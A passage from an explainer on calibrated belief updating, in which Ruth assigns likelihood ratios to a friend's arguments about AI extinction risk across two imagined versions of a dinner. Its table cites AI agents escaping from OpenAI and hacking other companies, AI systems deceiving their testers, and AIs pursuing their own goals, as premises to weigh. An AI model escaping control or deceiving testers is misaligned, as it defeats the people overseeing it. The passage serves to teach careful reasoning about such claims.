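5. For arguments she can't check, she has one chatbot argue for and another against, and questions both. She also asks whether she would have accepted her friend's argument if it had pointed the other way.
6. She gives each remaining reason a likelihood ratio, multiplies the ratios and applies the result to her starting odds of 1 to 19.
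7. She writes down what would raise or lower her estimate next, and by how much.

The ratios for Ruth's reasons need to multiply to about 12.7 to justify 40%. The table shows two imagined versions of the dinner, in which her friend was equally fluent but said different things. The ratios are Ruth's own judgments.

| What Ruth wrote down | What she finds | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| **Most of the change survives** | | |
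| AI agents escaped from OpenAI and hacked other companies | True, and somewhat less likely if AI were easy to control | 1.5 |
| Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence | True, according to the head of that work, and she had assumed there was a plan | 2 |
| AI now solves famous open problems in mathematics | True, and she had been picturing the chatbots of a few years ago | 1.5 |
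| An AI far more capable than people would probably pursue goals of its own | She still finds this more convincing than the reply after questioning both sides | 2 |
| **All four together** | **Her estimate becomes 32%** | **9** |
| **Most of the change does not survive** | | |
| Five stories of AI systems deceiving their testers | All five come from one experiment, which her friend picked out | 1.3 |
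| More than half of surveyed researchers give at least a 10% chance of extinction or something similarly severe | True, but her 5% already came from a similar survey | 1.1 |
| Drones hunt down the last survivors | This is a scene from a story | 1 |
| An AI far more capable than people would probably pursue goals of its own | The opposite argument convinces her just as easily | 1 |
| **All four together** | **Her estimate becomes 7%** | **1.43** |

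In the first version, 32% may still be a little high. More capable systems are better at escaping, so the incident and the progress in mathematics aren't fully independent. If Ruth lowers the combined ratio from 9 to 7 to allow for this, she gets 27%, which is well below 40% but over five times her old estimate. She can now say what the change is based on.

Her starting point matters in both versions. If she had started at 10% instead of 5%, she would have ended at 50% in the first version and 14% in the second, using the same ratios. So she should also check where the 5% came from.

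Her brother can go through the same steps with the engineer's reasons. In the second version of the dinner, Ruth could also tell her friend which of his reasons failed and ask whether he has better ones, because he may have chosen the most gripping ones for the evening.
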